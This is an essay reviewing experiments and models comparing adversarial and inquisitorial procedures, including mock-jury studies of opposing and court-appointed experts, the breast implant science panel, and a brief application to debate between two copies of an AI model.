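In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2010) compared the two procedures in laboratory disputes where someone was trying to hide a fact. The economist Gordon Tullock had argued that inquisitorial procedure is better at finding facts. Block, Parker and colleagues found that which procedure is better depends on what the opposing party knows about the hidden fact.

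Information is private when one party knows a damaging fact and the other doesn't suspect it. For example, a dealer sells a car that has been through a flood, and the buyer knows only that the engine failed. Information is correlated when the other party has some clue to the hidden fact. If the buyer has found river mud under the carpet, the dealer still knows far more about the flood, but the buyer knows what to ask about. In the experiments, inquisitorial procedure was better at revealing hidden facts when the information was private, and adversarial procedure was better when it was correlated.

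The likely reason is that a buyer who has no hint of the flood doesn't know what to ask, and the dealer's lawyer will not suggest any questions. A neutral investigator who asks every seller about a car's history may learn of the flood that way. But a buyer who has found the mud knows what to ask and has a motive to keep pressing, while an investigator with nothing at stake may accept the dealer's first explanation.

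Expert evidence can rest on knowledge that both sides share or on information that only one side has. Two toxicologists usually know each other's methods and where those methods tend to go wrong, so each is well placed to find weaknesses in the other's evidence. But a manufacturer's unpublished safety tests are private until the other side learns that they exist.

Defenders of adversarial procedure say that partisan lawyers investigate harder. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this by asking 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a case about a stabbing in a tavern. The students spent points to buy facts, and each fact cost more than the last. The researchers told half of them to win for a client and the other half to help the judge reach a fair decision.

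The partisan lawyers bought more facts than the neutral lawyers only when three-quarters of what they found went against their client. They then passed on almost nothing unfavourable. As a result, when the facts were split 25% to 75%, two opposing partisans gave the judge a split of about 36% to 64%, which made the weaker case look stronger than it was. Two neutral lawyers passed on roughly the split they had found. Lind and colleagues point out that this tilt towards the weaker case can be useful if the early facts happen to be unrepresentative. Otherwise, it misleads the judge.

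### Hearing only the strongest evidence

A court can still decide well when partisans select the evidence, because it can set one side's selection against the other's. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare two idealised courts. The adversarial court bases its estimate on the difference between the most favourable evidence from each party. The inquisitorial court averages a sample. They find that neither court is always more accurate.

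The simplest way to weigh one extreme against the other is to take the midpoint. Suppose the correct answer is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and there are ten pieces of evidence, each an imperfect measurement equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The plaintiff shows the court the highest and the defendant shows the lowest.

Statisticians measure the error of such an estimate by its variance, the average squared distance from the correct answer if one repeats the exercise many times. A single piece of evidence has a variance of 1/12, so the average of ten has a variance of 1/120. The highest and lowest of the ten each have a variance of 10/1452, and their covariance, which measures how far they move together, is 1/1452. The variance of the midpoint is therefore

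¼ × (10/1452 + 10/1452 + 2/1452) = 1/264.

The adversarial court hears only two of the ten pieces of evidence, but its typical error is about 0.06, compared with about 0.09 for the inquisitorial court, which averages all ten.

This happens because the scale stops at 0 and 1. With ten pieces spread evenly over it, the highest is nearly always close to 1 and the lowest close to 0, so the midpoint stays near 0.5. Most measurements instead cluster around a central value, with a few far out, in a bell shape. If the evidence has a bell shape with the same variance as before, the average of ten pieces still has a variance of 1/120, but the variance of the midpoint is about 1/65. The adversarial court hears only the extremes, which are now the least dependable pieces in the sample.

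The difference grows with more evidence. With a thousand pieces of evidence drawn from a bell curve instead of ten, the variance of the average falls to a hundredth of what it was. The variance of the midpoint falls only to about a third, because a longer search mostly turns up more extreme outliers. This is a problem for any arrangement in which the two sides can search with little effort and show only the evidence that helps them most.

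The midpoint's accuracy also depends on both sides searching equally hard. If the evidence has the bell shape and the plaintiff looks through 50 pieces while the defendant looks through only 10, the midpoint moves about 0.10 towards the plaintiff on average. That shift is larger than the inquisitorial court's typical error, and a court using the midpoint cannot correct for it unless it knows how many pieces each side looked at.

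### What a court can learn from silence

A court can also learn something when a party has no evidence to show. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, uses this to argue for adversarial procedure. He compares an arbitrator who investigates the dispute personally with one who listens to the interested parties, and finds that listening to the parties is strictly better even if the investigating arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are.

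A simple example shows how this can happen. A claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the plaintiff has a 90% chance of holding proof. If it is false, the defendant has a 50% chance of holding proof. Neither can forge anything. Nobody produces proof in 10% of the cases where the claim is true and in 50% of those where it is false. In these cases the arbitrator should rule against the plaintiff, who would probably have had proof if the claim were true. The arbitrator is then wrong only when the claim is true and the plaintiff has no proof, which is 5% of all cases.

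Suppose an investigating arbitrator has a 70% chance of finding the proof, the average of the two parties' chances. In the other 30% of cases the arbitrator has to guess and is wrong half of the time, so the error rate is 15%. The adversarial arbitrator does better by putting the burden of proof on the better-informed party. Improving that party's knowledge reduces errors, and the more unequal the parties' knowledge, the more the arbitrator can infer from their silence. In this simple version the advantage disappears if both parties have a 70% chance of holding proof, because silence then favors neither side.

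Shin's argument depends on an arbitrator who draws the right conclusion from silence. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, examined what people did when the proceedings failed to bring out the decisive facts. The participants did not reason as Shin's model requires. Those who decided under adversarial procedure tended more than the others to divide the money equally, which ignores the information that gives Shin's arbitrator an advantage. A court could perhaps build this reasoning into a rule about who bears the burden of proof, but someone would still have to know in advance which party is better informed.

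### When both sides have the same evidence

In many disputes, the experts have read the same studies and disagree about what they mean, with neither side hiding anything. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, model this as a contest in which each party offers an interpretation and the court chooses the one that seems to fit the evidence better.

If the court can always tell which interpretation fits better, both parties have to offer the best one. A plaintiff who exaggerates loses to a defendant who exaggerates less, so each side has reason to keep exaggerating less until neither exaggerates at all. The court then reaches the right answer even though it couldn't have worked it out alone, which is what supporters of debate between AI systems hope for.

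A court that is bad at comparing the two interpretations can make exaggeration profitable. Suppose the evidence best supports damages of $100,000 and the defendant argues for $50,000. A plaintiff who asks for $150,000 wins half of the time and gets the defendant's $50,000 otherwise, for an average of $100,000. Asking for $200,000 is less believable and wins only 40% of the time, but the average rises to $110,000.

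Froeb and colleagues describe the court's skill with a number λ. If L<sub>P</sub> and L<sub>D</sub> measure how well the plaintiff's and the defendant's interpretations fit the evidence, the plaintiff wins with probability

L<sub>P</sub><sup>λ</sup> / (L<sub>P</sub><sup>λ</sup> + L<sub>D</sub><sup>λ</sup>).

Suppose the plaintiff's interpretation fits the evidence three times as well as the defendant's. If λ is 0, the court decides at random and the plaintiff wins half of the time. If λ is 1, the plaintiff wins 75% of the time, and if it is 3, about 96%. When exaggeration reduces one party's credibility more than the other's, the court's decisions are biased on average towards the party with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. This bias disappears as λ rises or as the evidence accumulates.

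They measure this bias against an inquisitorial court that finds the best interpretation itself. Real neutral experts will not always do so, so the model shows the harm competition can do but not that an appointed expert would do better. The model fits the maths experiments well. On easy problems, the listeners could compare the advisers' reasons and earned 45 cents. On hard ones, λ was presumably close to zero.

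### Two copies of one AI model

Two copies of one AI model, each arguing for a different answer, would normally have correlated information because they have the same training. If the developer also gives them the same files, each has access to nearly everything the other might leave out, and can use it to locate weak steps in the other's argument. In the experiments by Block and colleagues, adversarial procedure did better when the two sides' information was correlated.

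One copy can still have private information if it did the research. Suppose it ran twelve analyses and wrote up the only one that worked. A second copy that reads only the write-up is in the position of the buyer who has not found the mud. It may suspect that researchers leave out failures, but it doesn't know of a particular failure to ask about. A neutral investigator who always asks for the full record would do better. The developer can also give the second copy the complete log before the debate starts, so that both copies have the same information.

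Giving both copies all the evidence also has drawbacks. In the simple version of Shin's argument, the evaluator learns from silence only because one party is more likely than the other to have proof, so the evaluator loses that advantage when the copies are equally informed. The copies can then disagree only about what the evidence means, and the result depends on whether the evaluator can compare their interpretations. The students' two advisers were equally informed too, since both had seen the answer.

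A debate between two copies of the same model cannot expose a mistake they share, and a third copy acting as a neutral investigator would probably miss it too.

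## Mock juries hearing opposing experts or one appointed by the court

The maths experiments had known correct answers but didn't involve a trial. Psychologists who study juries use mock trials in which they control the quality of the evidence. They invent a short case in which an expert relies on a piece of research, make the research sound in some versions and seriously flawed in others, and give each version to different people. Jurors who can judge expert evidence should believe the expert more when the research is sound.

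Many of these experiments test the US Supreme Court's assumption in its *Daubert* decision that cross-examination and contrary evidence would expose weak expert evidence if it reached a jury. An opposing expert can change jurors' minds in two ways. Jurors may show sensitivity, believing sound expert evidence more than flawed expert evidence, or they may show blanket scepticism, believing all expert evidence less, regardless of its quality.

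The invented figures below show how to tell these reactions apart. Each is the percentage of jurors who find for the side that called the original expert.

| | Sound research | Flawed research |
|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 60% | 60% |
| Opposing expert, jurors become sensitive | 60% | 30% |
| Opposing expert, jurors become sceptical of everything | 40% | 40% |

An experimenter who tested only flawed research would see the figure fall with either reaction, and might conclude that opposing experts work. The problem appears only in the column for sound research, where the sceptical jurors have stopped believing an expert they should have believed.

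Whether blanket scepticism helps or harms depends on how many experts rely on sound research. Suppose jurors should find for the expert's side when the research is sound and against it when the research is flawed. If half of all experts rely on sound research, jurors are right 50% of the time with no opposing expert, 65% if they become sensitive to the quality of the research, and 50% if they become sceptical. If only one expert in five relies on sound research, blanket scepticism raises the share of right verdicts from 44% to 56%. If four in five do, it lowers the share from 56% to 44%. Similarly, an evaluator who learns to doubt everything an AI explainer says will do better with a bad system and worse with a good one.

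### When a second expert disagrees

The psychologist Brian Cutler and colleagues drew the same distinction for experts who testify about the reliability of eyewitnesses. Such an expert should make jurors doubt a witness who had a poor view of the crime and believe one who had a good view. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review of 12 experiments from before 1995. The expert made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses in ten. The reviewers could check for sensitivity in eight, and it had increased in only two.

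When one expert helps jurors, an opposing expert can undo the benefit. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) describes an experiment by Cutler and Steven Penrod in which a single expert made jurors pay more attention to how well the witness could see. When another expert disputed the research, jurors trusted the identification less but paid less attention to the viewing conditions. In a later experiment, adding an opposing expert lowered jurors' opinion of psychology as a science.

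Those experiments varied the quality of the eyewitness evidence, not the quality of the expert's research. Filling in every cell of the table above requires varying both the quality of the research and the presence of an opposing expert. According to Austin, only two experiments had done this up to 2013, both by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera.

In their 2008 experiment, members of the public read about a child sexual abuse trial in which the defence called an expert. In some versions the expert's research was sound. In others it had no control group (a comparable set of people who did not receive the treatment), or the researchers had failed to vary the order of their interview questions. Some jurors read only the defence expert's testimony. The rest also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who criticised the research methods in some versions and did not address them in others.

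Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether the defence's research was sound or flawed and whether or not the prosecution's expert had mentioned that research's methods. Hans points out that the jurors recognised the better research as better, but the opposing expert didn't improve their ability to do so.

Some of this shift is reasonable, since a juror who learns that a second qualified person disagrees has a reason to be less sure. But an expert who finds real flaws in the research should reduce jurors' confidence more than one who never discusses it, and these jurors did not make that distinction.

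The other experiment, published in 2009, gave a slightly more hopeful result. Jurors heard a sexual harassment case in which the plaintiff's research had a control group in some versions and not in others. When the opposing expert criticised the methods, jurors rated the research without a control group as less valid and the expert who relied on it as less competent, but their verdicts did not reflect this. Jurors also thought less of the plaintiff's expert whenever anyone testified for the other side, so opposing testimony made them somewhat more sensitive to the flaw and somewhat more sceptical whether or not the research was flawed. Kovera's own review of the field, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, counts both experiments as failures for the opposing expert, which is fair if the aim is better verdicts.

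The website of Kovera's laboratory gives two explanations for the scepticism. Opposing experts remind jurors that experts may be "hired guns", and their disagreement suggests that scientists in the field are undecided. Jurors can draw either conclusion without understanding the research.

Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, tried to correct for jurors' attitudes to experts and for how they hear about an expert's credentials, but the results were inconclusive. According to the Association for Psychological Science article, Kovera, with Angela Jones's help, had more success with a simpler change in 2015.

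The opposing expert used a visual demonstration to explain each flaw to jurors and show how it undermined the other expert's conclusion. With that help, jurors distinguished reliable from unreliable research. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that jurors ignore criticism of methods partly because they can't follow it when they only hear it.

Newer experiments on forensic evidence look more favourable to opposing experts. Hans describes one from 2021 in which the prosecution relied on a fingerprint. A defence expert could cancel out this evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to judge or that it ruled the defendant out. An expert who discussed the methods and error rates of fingerprint work had less effect. But in a 2024 experiment, a defence expert who described research on the limits of firearms examination reduced the effect of the prosecution's examiner.

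Hans contrasts these results with Levett and Kovera's, but the two sets don't necessarily conflict. A defence expert who cancels out the prosecution's evidence has lowered jurors' belief in it, which could reflect sensitivity to its quality or blanket scepticism. We can't tell which without knowing whether the same expert would also have cancelled out a good fingerprint match. The fingerprint experiment does suggest that jurors can more easily use a criticism of the evidence in front of them than a warning about a whole field.

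### Cross-examination about the research

Kovera, Bradley McAuliff and Kellye Hebert tested cross-examination in 1999. Students playing jurors heard a psychologist testify in a sexual harassment case about a study that either did or did not measure what it was supposed to measure. The opposing lawyer asked about either the psychologist's qualifications or the research methods. Austin reports that the questions about methods did not help the students judge the study. They relied on simpler cues instead, and found the research less persuasive if its participants were undergraduates rather than workers. That was a reasonable concern in a workplace case, but it didn't tell them whether the study measured what it was supposed to.

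Whether cross-examination helps seems to depend on the flaw. Austin and Kovera later found that a longer cross-examination about methods did make students more sensitive to a missing control group. Many people already have some understanding of this flaw, since 60% of American adults in a national survey cited by Hans could identify the value of a control group.

Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarises Austin's next experiment, which used less familiar flaws. A psychologist had tested a pupil's intelligence. In one version of the trial, the test gave inconsistent results. In another, the psychologist knew beforehand what result to expect, which can influence how a tester scores the answers. During cross-examination, the psychologist openly admitted that the flaw could make the result invalid, which is probably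 about as much as a lawyer could hope for. The 192 mock jurors still judged the test no better than jurors who had heard no questions about its quality. The researchers divided them among several versions of the trial, however, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Real lawyers would probably ask worse questions. When Kovera and colleagues gave lawyers descriptions of sound and flawed research, the lawyers rarely planned to ask about flaws in the study design. They were as likely to challenge the sound study's design as the flawed studies' designs, according to the Association for Psychological Science article.

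Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, got a better result. They played an audio recording of a trial to 192 students in 32 juries of six. The plaintiff blamed his colon cancer on PCBs, the industrial chemicals from the *Joiner* case, and each side called an expert who had studied rats. One expert's study had a control group and a realistic method of dosing the rats, and had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The other expert's study had none of these. The researchers varied which side had the better study and gave the two experts similar credentials, fees and records of testifying, so jurors could identify the better expert only from the research.

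Lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they testified for the same side. In half of the juries, the lawyer also questioned the weaker expert about the flaws in that expert's study. The researchers combined each juror's verdict and confidence into a score from 1 (certain of the verdict that the weaker study supported) to 22 (certain of the verdict that the better study supported). In Salerno and colleagues' statistical model, questions about the flaws raised this score by about four points. The plain averages before jurors discussed the case differed by much less, at 16.3 for jurors who had heard the questions and 15.3 for the others.

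The design also favours cross-examination, because no lawyer attacked the better expert's research. Jurors who lost faith in whichever expert was questioned about methods would have reached the right verdict. Austin made the same criticism of an earlier experiment by Salerno and McCauley. If lawyers attack sound and flawed research equally often, as Kovera's results suggest, jurors in a real trial may not have this cue. To rule out this explanation, an experiment would need a lawyer to attack the better study too, with plausible but wrong objections.

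### What changed when jurors talked

Most mock-jury experiments stop before deliberation, the discussion in which a jury tries to agree on a verdict. Salerno and colleagues let each jury deliberate for up to half an hour and asked the jurors to rate both experts' credibility from 1 to 6 before and after.

| Cross-examination of the weaker expert | Better expert, before and after | Weaker expert, before and after |
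|---|---|---|
| Credentials and pay | 4.64, then 4.76 | 4.88, then 4.36 |
| Credentials, pay and the study's flaws | 4.52, then 5.07 | 4.45, then 3.52 |

Before the discussion, even jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally. Afterwards they rated the better expert 1.55 points higher than the weaker one, compared with 0.40 points among the other juries. The better expert's rating rose while the weaker expert's fell, so these jurors were distinguishing between the experts rather than becoming sceptical of both. The lawyer's questions seem to have given jurors something to explain to each other, and many seem to have understood its importance only during the discussion. The researchers suggest this could be one reason why experiments without deliberation have found cross-examination useless.

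The verdict scores are harder to interpret. The researchers selected students who especially liked or disliked effortful thinking, and aimed to put three of each on every jury. They report that deliberation made everyone more accurate after questions about the flaws. Without those questions, the students who disliked effortful thinking became less accurate, though this decline narrowly missed statistical significance. But the average verdict score rose by about 1.2 points during deliberation with or without the questions, so the credibility ratings are better evidence that cross-examination improved the discussion.

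Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the better study supported. About a fifth could not agree in time, so roughly as many juries agreed on the wrong verdict as on the right one. This is puzzling, because jurors' private scores after deliberation averaged about 17 out of 22, and juries whose members mostly favour the right verdict should usually reach it.

Of the jurors' 1,642 comments on the experts, 80% concerned the research and only 14% concerned things like credentials and pay. Juries that devoted a larger share of their comments to credentials and pay were more likely to reach the right verdict. Salerno and colleagues think that jurors who already favoured the better expert used these points to persuade other jurors who did not follow the science. If so, they persuaded others with irrelevant facts, since the two experts had similar credentials and fees. The result is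 tentative because it barely reached statistical significance with 32 juries, and the researchers observed what jurors chose to say instead of assigning it.

Deliberation has helped with other kinds of evidence. Hans and colleagues tested mock jurors' understanding of DNA evidence before and after deliberation. Jurors with less formal education understood less at the start and gained the most from the discussion. An evaluator working alone lacks the benefit a jury can get from its best-informed member.

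### An expert from the court

If jurors distrust opposing experts for being paid to disagree, they might find a court-appointed expert easier to believe. Trial lawyers fear that jurors would accept that expert's testimony without enough scrutiny.

*Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts* (Brekke, Enko and colleagues, 1991) reports an experiment in which 686 registered voters watched a video of a re-enacted rape trial. Of these, 540 deliberated in juries and 146 served as alternates who did not. The expert testified about either a lie-detector test or rape trauma syndrome, a pattern of psychological reactions to rape, and the testimony was one-sided in some versions and balanced in others. In half of the versions with an expert, the prosecution called the expert and lawyers asked the questions. In the other half, the court had appointed the expert and the judge asked the questions. A separate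 group heard no expert.

The jurors gave the court's expert no more weight than the prosecution's. But those who deliberated responded less to the content of the court expert's testimony, and Austin adds that they remembered less of it. They also found the trial with lawyers more interesting. Perhaps jurors listen less carefully to someone they assume to be fair. If so, they might fail to notice when a neutral expert's account is one-sided, even without showing the deference that trial lawyers warn about.

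The experiment can't show whether the appointment caused this, because the judge's questioning may have been duller than the lawyers'. No participants watched lawyers cross-examine the court's expert, though American rules allow this.

Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, found much more deference. Mock jurors heard a car accident injury claim with a medical expert on each side. In some versions, the court appointed a third medical expert, who agreed with either the plaintiff or the defendant. The plaintiff was always an individual, and the defendant was either an individual or a corporation. Jurors sided with the court's expert except when that expert favoured a corporation.

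A difference in design may explain the two experiments' results. Brekke and colleagues replaced a party-retained expert with a neutral one, whereas Cooper and Hall added a neutral expert to two who already disagreed. Jurors who can't decide between two doctors have good reason to welcome a third. But Cooper and Hall's court-appointed expert also gave one side a two-to-one majority. Jurors may have counted experts without caring who had appointed them, and a version in which one of the parties retained the third expert would have tested this.

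The results also don't show that jurors trusted the neutral expert too much. That would require versions in which the court's expert was wrong and jurors still agreed. The exception for corporations shows that jurors do not treat the court's expert as infallible, which fits the nine Pennsylvania juries that disagreed with a neutral doctor in Gross's sample. But this independence is not reassuring, since the jurors apparently rejected the expert because of who would benefit and not because of anything wrong with the medical evidence.

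These experiments leave open whether jurors become sceptical because an opposing expert is partisan or simply because two experts disagree. A critic appointed by the court should help if partisanship is the cause, but should make little difference if the cause is disagreement. In 2005 the National Science Foundation gave John Jay College in New York $12,820 to study this question. The researchers planned to compare how well court-appointed and opposing experts protect against flawed research.

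The closest test is an experiment by Austin and Kovera, which Austin describes. They compared an expert hired by the defence with experts appointed by the court, under both adversarial and inquisitorial questioning. Neither the source of the appointment nor the style of questioning affected the verdict, and a court appointment did not help jurors tell sound research from flawed research. But only 71% of the jurors noticed who had hired the expert. If the appointment could affect only those jurors, the experiment would have understated its effect by more than a quarter. Robertson and Yokum found with blinded experts that jurors can respond to an expert's independence when they know about it. A judge who wants a neutral expert's status to matter should therefore probably announce it clearly.

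Even jurors who know perfectly well that the court appointed an expert might not become more sensitive to the quality of the research. They would know which expert has less reason to mislead them, but that wouldn't help them recognise a missing control group. Jurors who simply defer to the neutral expert will reach the right answer if the expert is right, even without understanding the research, but they have no protection if the expert is wrong.

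### Mock verdicts and real ones

Kovera wrote or supervised much of the research on whether jurors can spot bad science, so many of these experiments share the same methods, and sometimes the same cases. They often use students as mock jurors or give jurors short written summaries. A real juror may spend days listening to witnesses, and knows that someone's money or freedom depends on the outcome. That could make jurors more careful, though more time is not always enough. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, the juries that talked the most were less likely to reach the right verdict, possibly because juries that found the case hardest needed longer.

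A change in verdicts also doesn't establish a change in accuracy, because a flawed study can reach a true conclusion and a jury that rejects a sound study may still have other evidence for its verdict. For the same reason, jurors may have noticed a flaw even if their verdict didn't change. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, people eligible for jury service rated expert testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently follow these ratings. They may have noticed a weakness in the testimony without knowing how much it should matter to the case, which is harder to judge.

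Jurors' ratings can also mislead by showing an influence that does not carry over to the verdict. The National Institute of Justice describes an experiment in which a forensic scientist's experience influenced jurors' ratings more than whether scientists had validated the method, but did not seem to affect the verdict.

Studies of real juries are more encouraging. Hans reports that jurors in 50 Arizona civil trials asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. In recordings of the deliberations, jurors discussed the substance of the testimony, and those who understood it best helped the others. But juries can focus on the substance and still reach the wrong answer. In the PCB experiment, juries also spent most of their time on the research, and most did not reach the verdict it supported.

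Researchers have also asked judges what verdict they would have reached in cases that juries decided. In one large study, judges agreed with the jury 78% of the time, and other studies found that judges and juries disagreed about as often in complex trials as in simple ones. If juries often went wrong because the science confused them, we would expect more disagreement in the complex trials. This evidence is somewhat weaker if judges have as much trouble with science as jurors do, because both could then make the same mistakes.

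Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, examined 13 complex jury trials and found that 11 of the verdicts were at least moderately defensible. In one of the cases Hans describes, several people with asbestosis, a lung disease, sued together. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time, and the jury awarded damages on the assumption that all of them would become as ill as the sickest. The disease varies from person to person, but the defence called nobody to explain this. An opposing expert would have helped the jurors by telling them this simple fact, even without making them better judges of research.

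## The science panel in the American breast implant cases

In the 1990s, tens of thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants. Many claimed that silicone had given them diseases affecting the whole body, such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the patient's own tissue. Some early juries awarded damages, but jurors and judges in such mass lawsuits often reached very different conclusions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wars of 'Expert Witnesses' May Be Headed for a Truce*.

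In 1992 a panel of federal judges put Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama in charge of preparing the federal cases for trial. By October 1999 he had received more than 27,000. Once a case was ready, he would return it to the court it came from, where a new jury would hear the two sides' experts argue about the same studies.

Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) studied the cases for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Their report, *Neutral Science Panels*, describes how Judge Pointer came to appoint neutral experts. When one manufacturer suggested a national panel in 1994, Pointer refused because he expected that it would be expensive and that new studies would make its work out of date. Two years later, judges in New York and Oregon began looking for neutral experts. The women's lawyers feared that a series of local panels would exhaust their resources and lead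 judges to exclude their experts, so they asked Pointer for a national one. One of the lawyers called it "our last chance to keep the right to jury trials alive".

This time the manufacturers objected, mainly arguing that a judge managing pretrial work had no power to create evidence for trials elsewhere. Pointer wondered whether they were "mimicking Br'er Rabbit", the folk-tale character who gets what he wants by pretending to dread it. Pointer granted the request in May 1996.

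### What Rule 706 allows

Pointer used Federal Rule of Evidence 706, which lets a judge appoint one or more experts. The judge can choose people the parties have never heard of, but the experts must consent. The judge must explain their duties in writing or at a conference. The older text of the rule, quoted in FindLaw's *Assisting the Court*, lets any party take an expert's deposition (questioning under oath before trial) and cross-examine the expert, even if that party called the expert as a witness.

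Public money pays for a court-appointed expert in criminal cases and in cases where the government takes someone's land. In other cases the parties pay, and the judge can make the loser pay the whole bill at the end.

The rule doesn't settle who should call the expert if neither side wants to. The committee that drafted it noted the concern that court-appointed experts "acquire an aura of infallibility to which they are not entitled", but mock-jury experiments have given mixed results on whether jurors defer to such experts.

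### Looking for experts without an opinion

Pointer used three selectors a New York judge had already chosen (a law professor, a mathematician and a physicist with a law degree) and added three doctors. The six looked for one leading researcher in each of four fields: epidemiology, immunology, toxicology and rheumatology (the study of joint and connective tissue diseases). They ruled out anyone who had studied breast implants, testified about them or taken a public position on whether they caused disease.

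The search for panel members took six months and involved calls to hundreds of scientists. The selectors spent about half their time checking for conflicts of interest, including more than 100 hours searching databases. Many candidates, especially toxicologists, had worked for the manufacturers, and they did not always mention it on the telephone. One said he had no conflicts, but when he received a form to sign, he revealed that a defendant had paid him a five-figure sum for testifying six months earlier.

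The selectors chose Betty Diamond for immunology, Barbara Hulka for epidemiology, Nancy Kerkvliet for toxicology and Peter Tugwell for rheumatology. All four had turned down the role at least once. The selectors had told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year.

Excluding experts who have taken a public position can exclude those who know the subject best. In Oregon, a prominent rheumatologist wrote in a newspaper that implants did not cause connective tissue disease. Most of the state's other rheumatologists endorsed the article, which made them ineligible to advise the court. If they were right, they were excluded for having already reached the correct answer. But a court that appointed one of them would have had trouble persuading the women who were suing that it had not prejudged the case.

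### What the panel concluded

Pointer asked the panel whether existing research gave "a reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants cause or worsen connective tissue diseases or immune system disorders. He also asked whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree with the panel's answers. The members were to review published work without doing their own research or examining patients. Pointer left out local problems, such as pain or hardened tissue around the implant.

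After the parties sent the panel more than 2,000 documents, Pointer had each side list the 40 most important articles for each member. Business Insurance's *Judge Convenes Medical Panel to Assess Breast Implant Claims* (1997) reported that the panel spent three days in Birmingham, Alabama, in July 1997 hearing the parties' experts. The members later ran a second hearing themselves. One defence lawyer told Hooper and colleagues that the parties' experts were more candid in front of scientific peers and made admissions that lawyers would not normally have obtained.

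In November 1998 all four members signed a report concluding that there was no such scientific basis. Hulka found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases, individually or together. Kerkvliet concluded that in most animal studies silicone did not make autoimmune disease more common or more severe. Diamond and Tugwell found many of the human studies poorly designed, and neither found a distinctive effect of silicone in the rest. Hulka's result is stronger because it counts against a link, whereas poor studies only show that the women's evidence was weak.

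In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, published a broader review, *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants*. The committee agreed with the panel about disease, but it also covered the local problems that Pointer had left out and considered them the main safety concern. The agreement makes it less likely that the panel made an unusual mistake, but it is not fully independent confirmation, because both groups relied on much the same studies and the review has an appendix assessing the panel's report.

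### Questioning the panel

The parties' lawyers questioned the panel after it reported. In February 1999 each side had up to three hours with each member and had to submit its questions in advance. In April the lawyers questioned the members again on video for eight consecutive days, so that courts around the country could show the recording to juries.

The women's lawyers also asked for the members' notes, drafts and messages to each other. The manufacturers replied that these were private, like an arbitrator's deliberations. Pointer disagreed because the panel members were witnesses and were not deciding the case, but he examined disputed notes himself and limited who could see them. One member had deliberately overwritten each draft because she expected such a request, which left the lawyers with less to examine.

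The first round of questioning led the women's lawyers to a possible conflict of interest. A panel member, whom Hooper and colleagues do not name, had raised money from manufacturers for a conference unrelated to implants. The member had declared $5,000 from one defendant but not $500 from another, and had also received $750 for attending a half-day conference. A statistician who helped the member was doing work paid for by a foreign subsidiary of the same defendant, and nobody had checked the statistician for conflicts. Members were instructed on the declaration form to report any changes to the selectors, who had since disbanded.

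The women's lawyers asked Pointer to remove all four members and withdraw the report. He refused, finding that the member's work was unbiased and that most of the contacts came after the report was public. He had allowed members to deal with drug companies on other subjects because he thought a ban would exclude many of the best-qualified academics. But he let the lawyers ask on video about the payments, although the member protested and had threatened to resign.

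Another incident drew less attention than the conference money but may matter more, because it concerned the question the panel had to answer. A manufacturer's paid consultant discussed central studies with a panel member, gave an opinion on the women's legal claims and recommended a book that favoured the manufacturers. The member did not know about the consulting work and put the consultant on the programme for the panel's second hearing.

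### What it cost, and the cheaper version in Oregon

Judge Robert Jones of Oregon had about 70 of the cases and did not wait for the national panel. He appointed four technical advisers under his general powers instead of Rule 706, so they advised him and did not testify to a jury. His first cousin, a biochemistry professor with no ties to the litigation, helped him find them, and neither side objected.

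Three of the advisers heard the parties' experts over four days, and Jones added the fourth, a biochemist, afterwards. Each adviser wrote a separate report on whether the women's experts had used sound methods. The immunologist, the rheumatologist and the biochemist found little scientific support for the women's claims. The epidemiologist thought the women's epidemiologists had generally used accepted methods, but in December 1996 Jones ruled that the women's experts, including the epidemiologists, could not testify that implants caused disease. He put his judgment on hold until Pointer's panel reported. The cases settled, so no appeal court reviewed his approach.

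| | Oregon advisers | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | about 70 | about 27,000 |
| Time | about 4 months | about 3 years |
| Selecting and paying the experts | $76,000 | $940,000 |
| Lawyers to represent the experts | none | $1,158,000 |
| Editing the video, up to December 2000 | none | $165,000 |
| Total per case | about $1,100 | about $84 |

The national panel cost far more in total but much less per case. More than half of the money went to lawyers who guided the scientists through an unfamiliar procedure and protected their interests. Most members thought they could have finished in a year with firmer deadlines.

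### Why judges seldom appoint experts

Cecil and Willging (1993) surveyed active federal trial judges in *Court-Appointed Experts*. Only 86 of the 431 who replied had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, though 87% of the judges who answered a further question thought such experts could be helpful in some cases.

The researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Fifty said that only exceptional cases need one. Thirty-nine mentioned respect for adversarial procedure, including one who had been a litigator for 30 years and doubted that a judge could find a better expert than the lawyers. Fourteen mentioned the difficulty of finding a neutral person. Payment was another common problem, especially when one party is poor. Judges also tend to realize only just before the trial that they need help, when it is too late to find anyone. The parties seldom alert them to the need, and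 had suggested the appointment in only seven of 61 cases.

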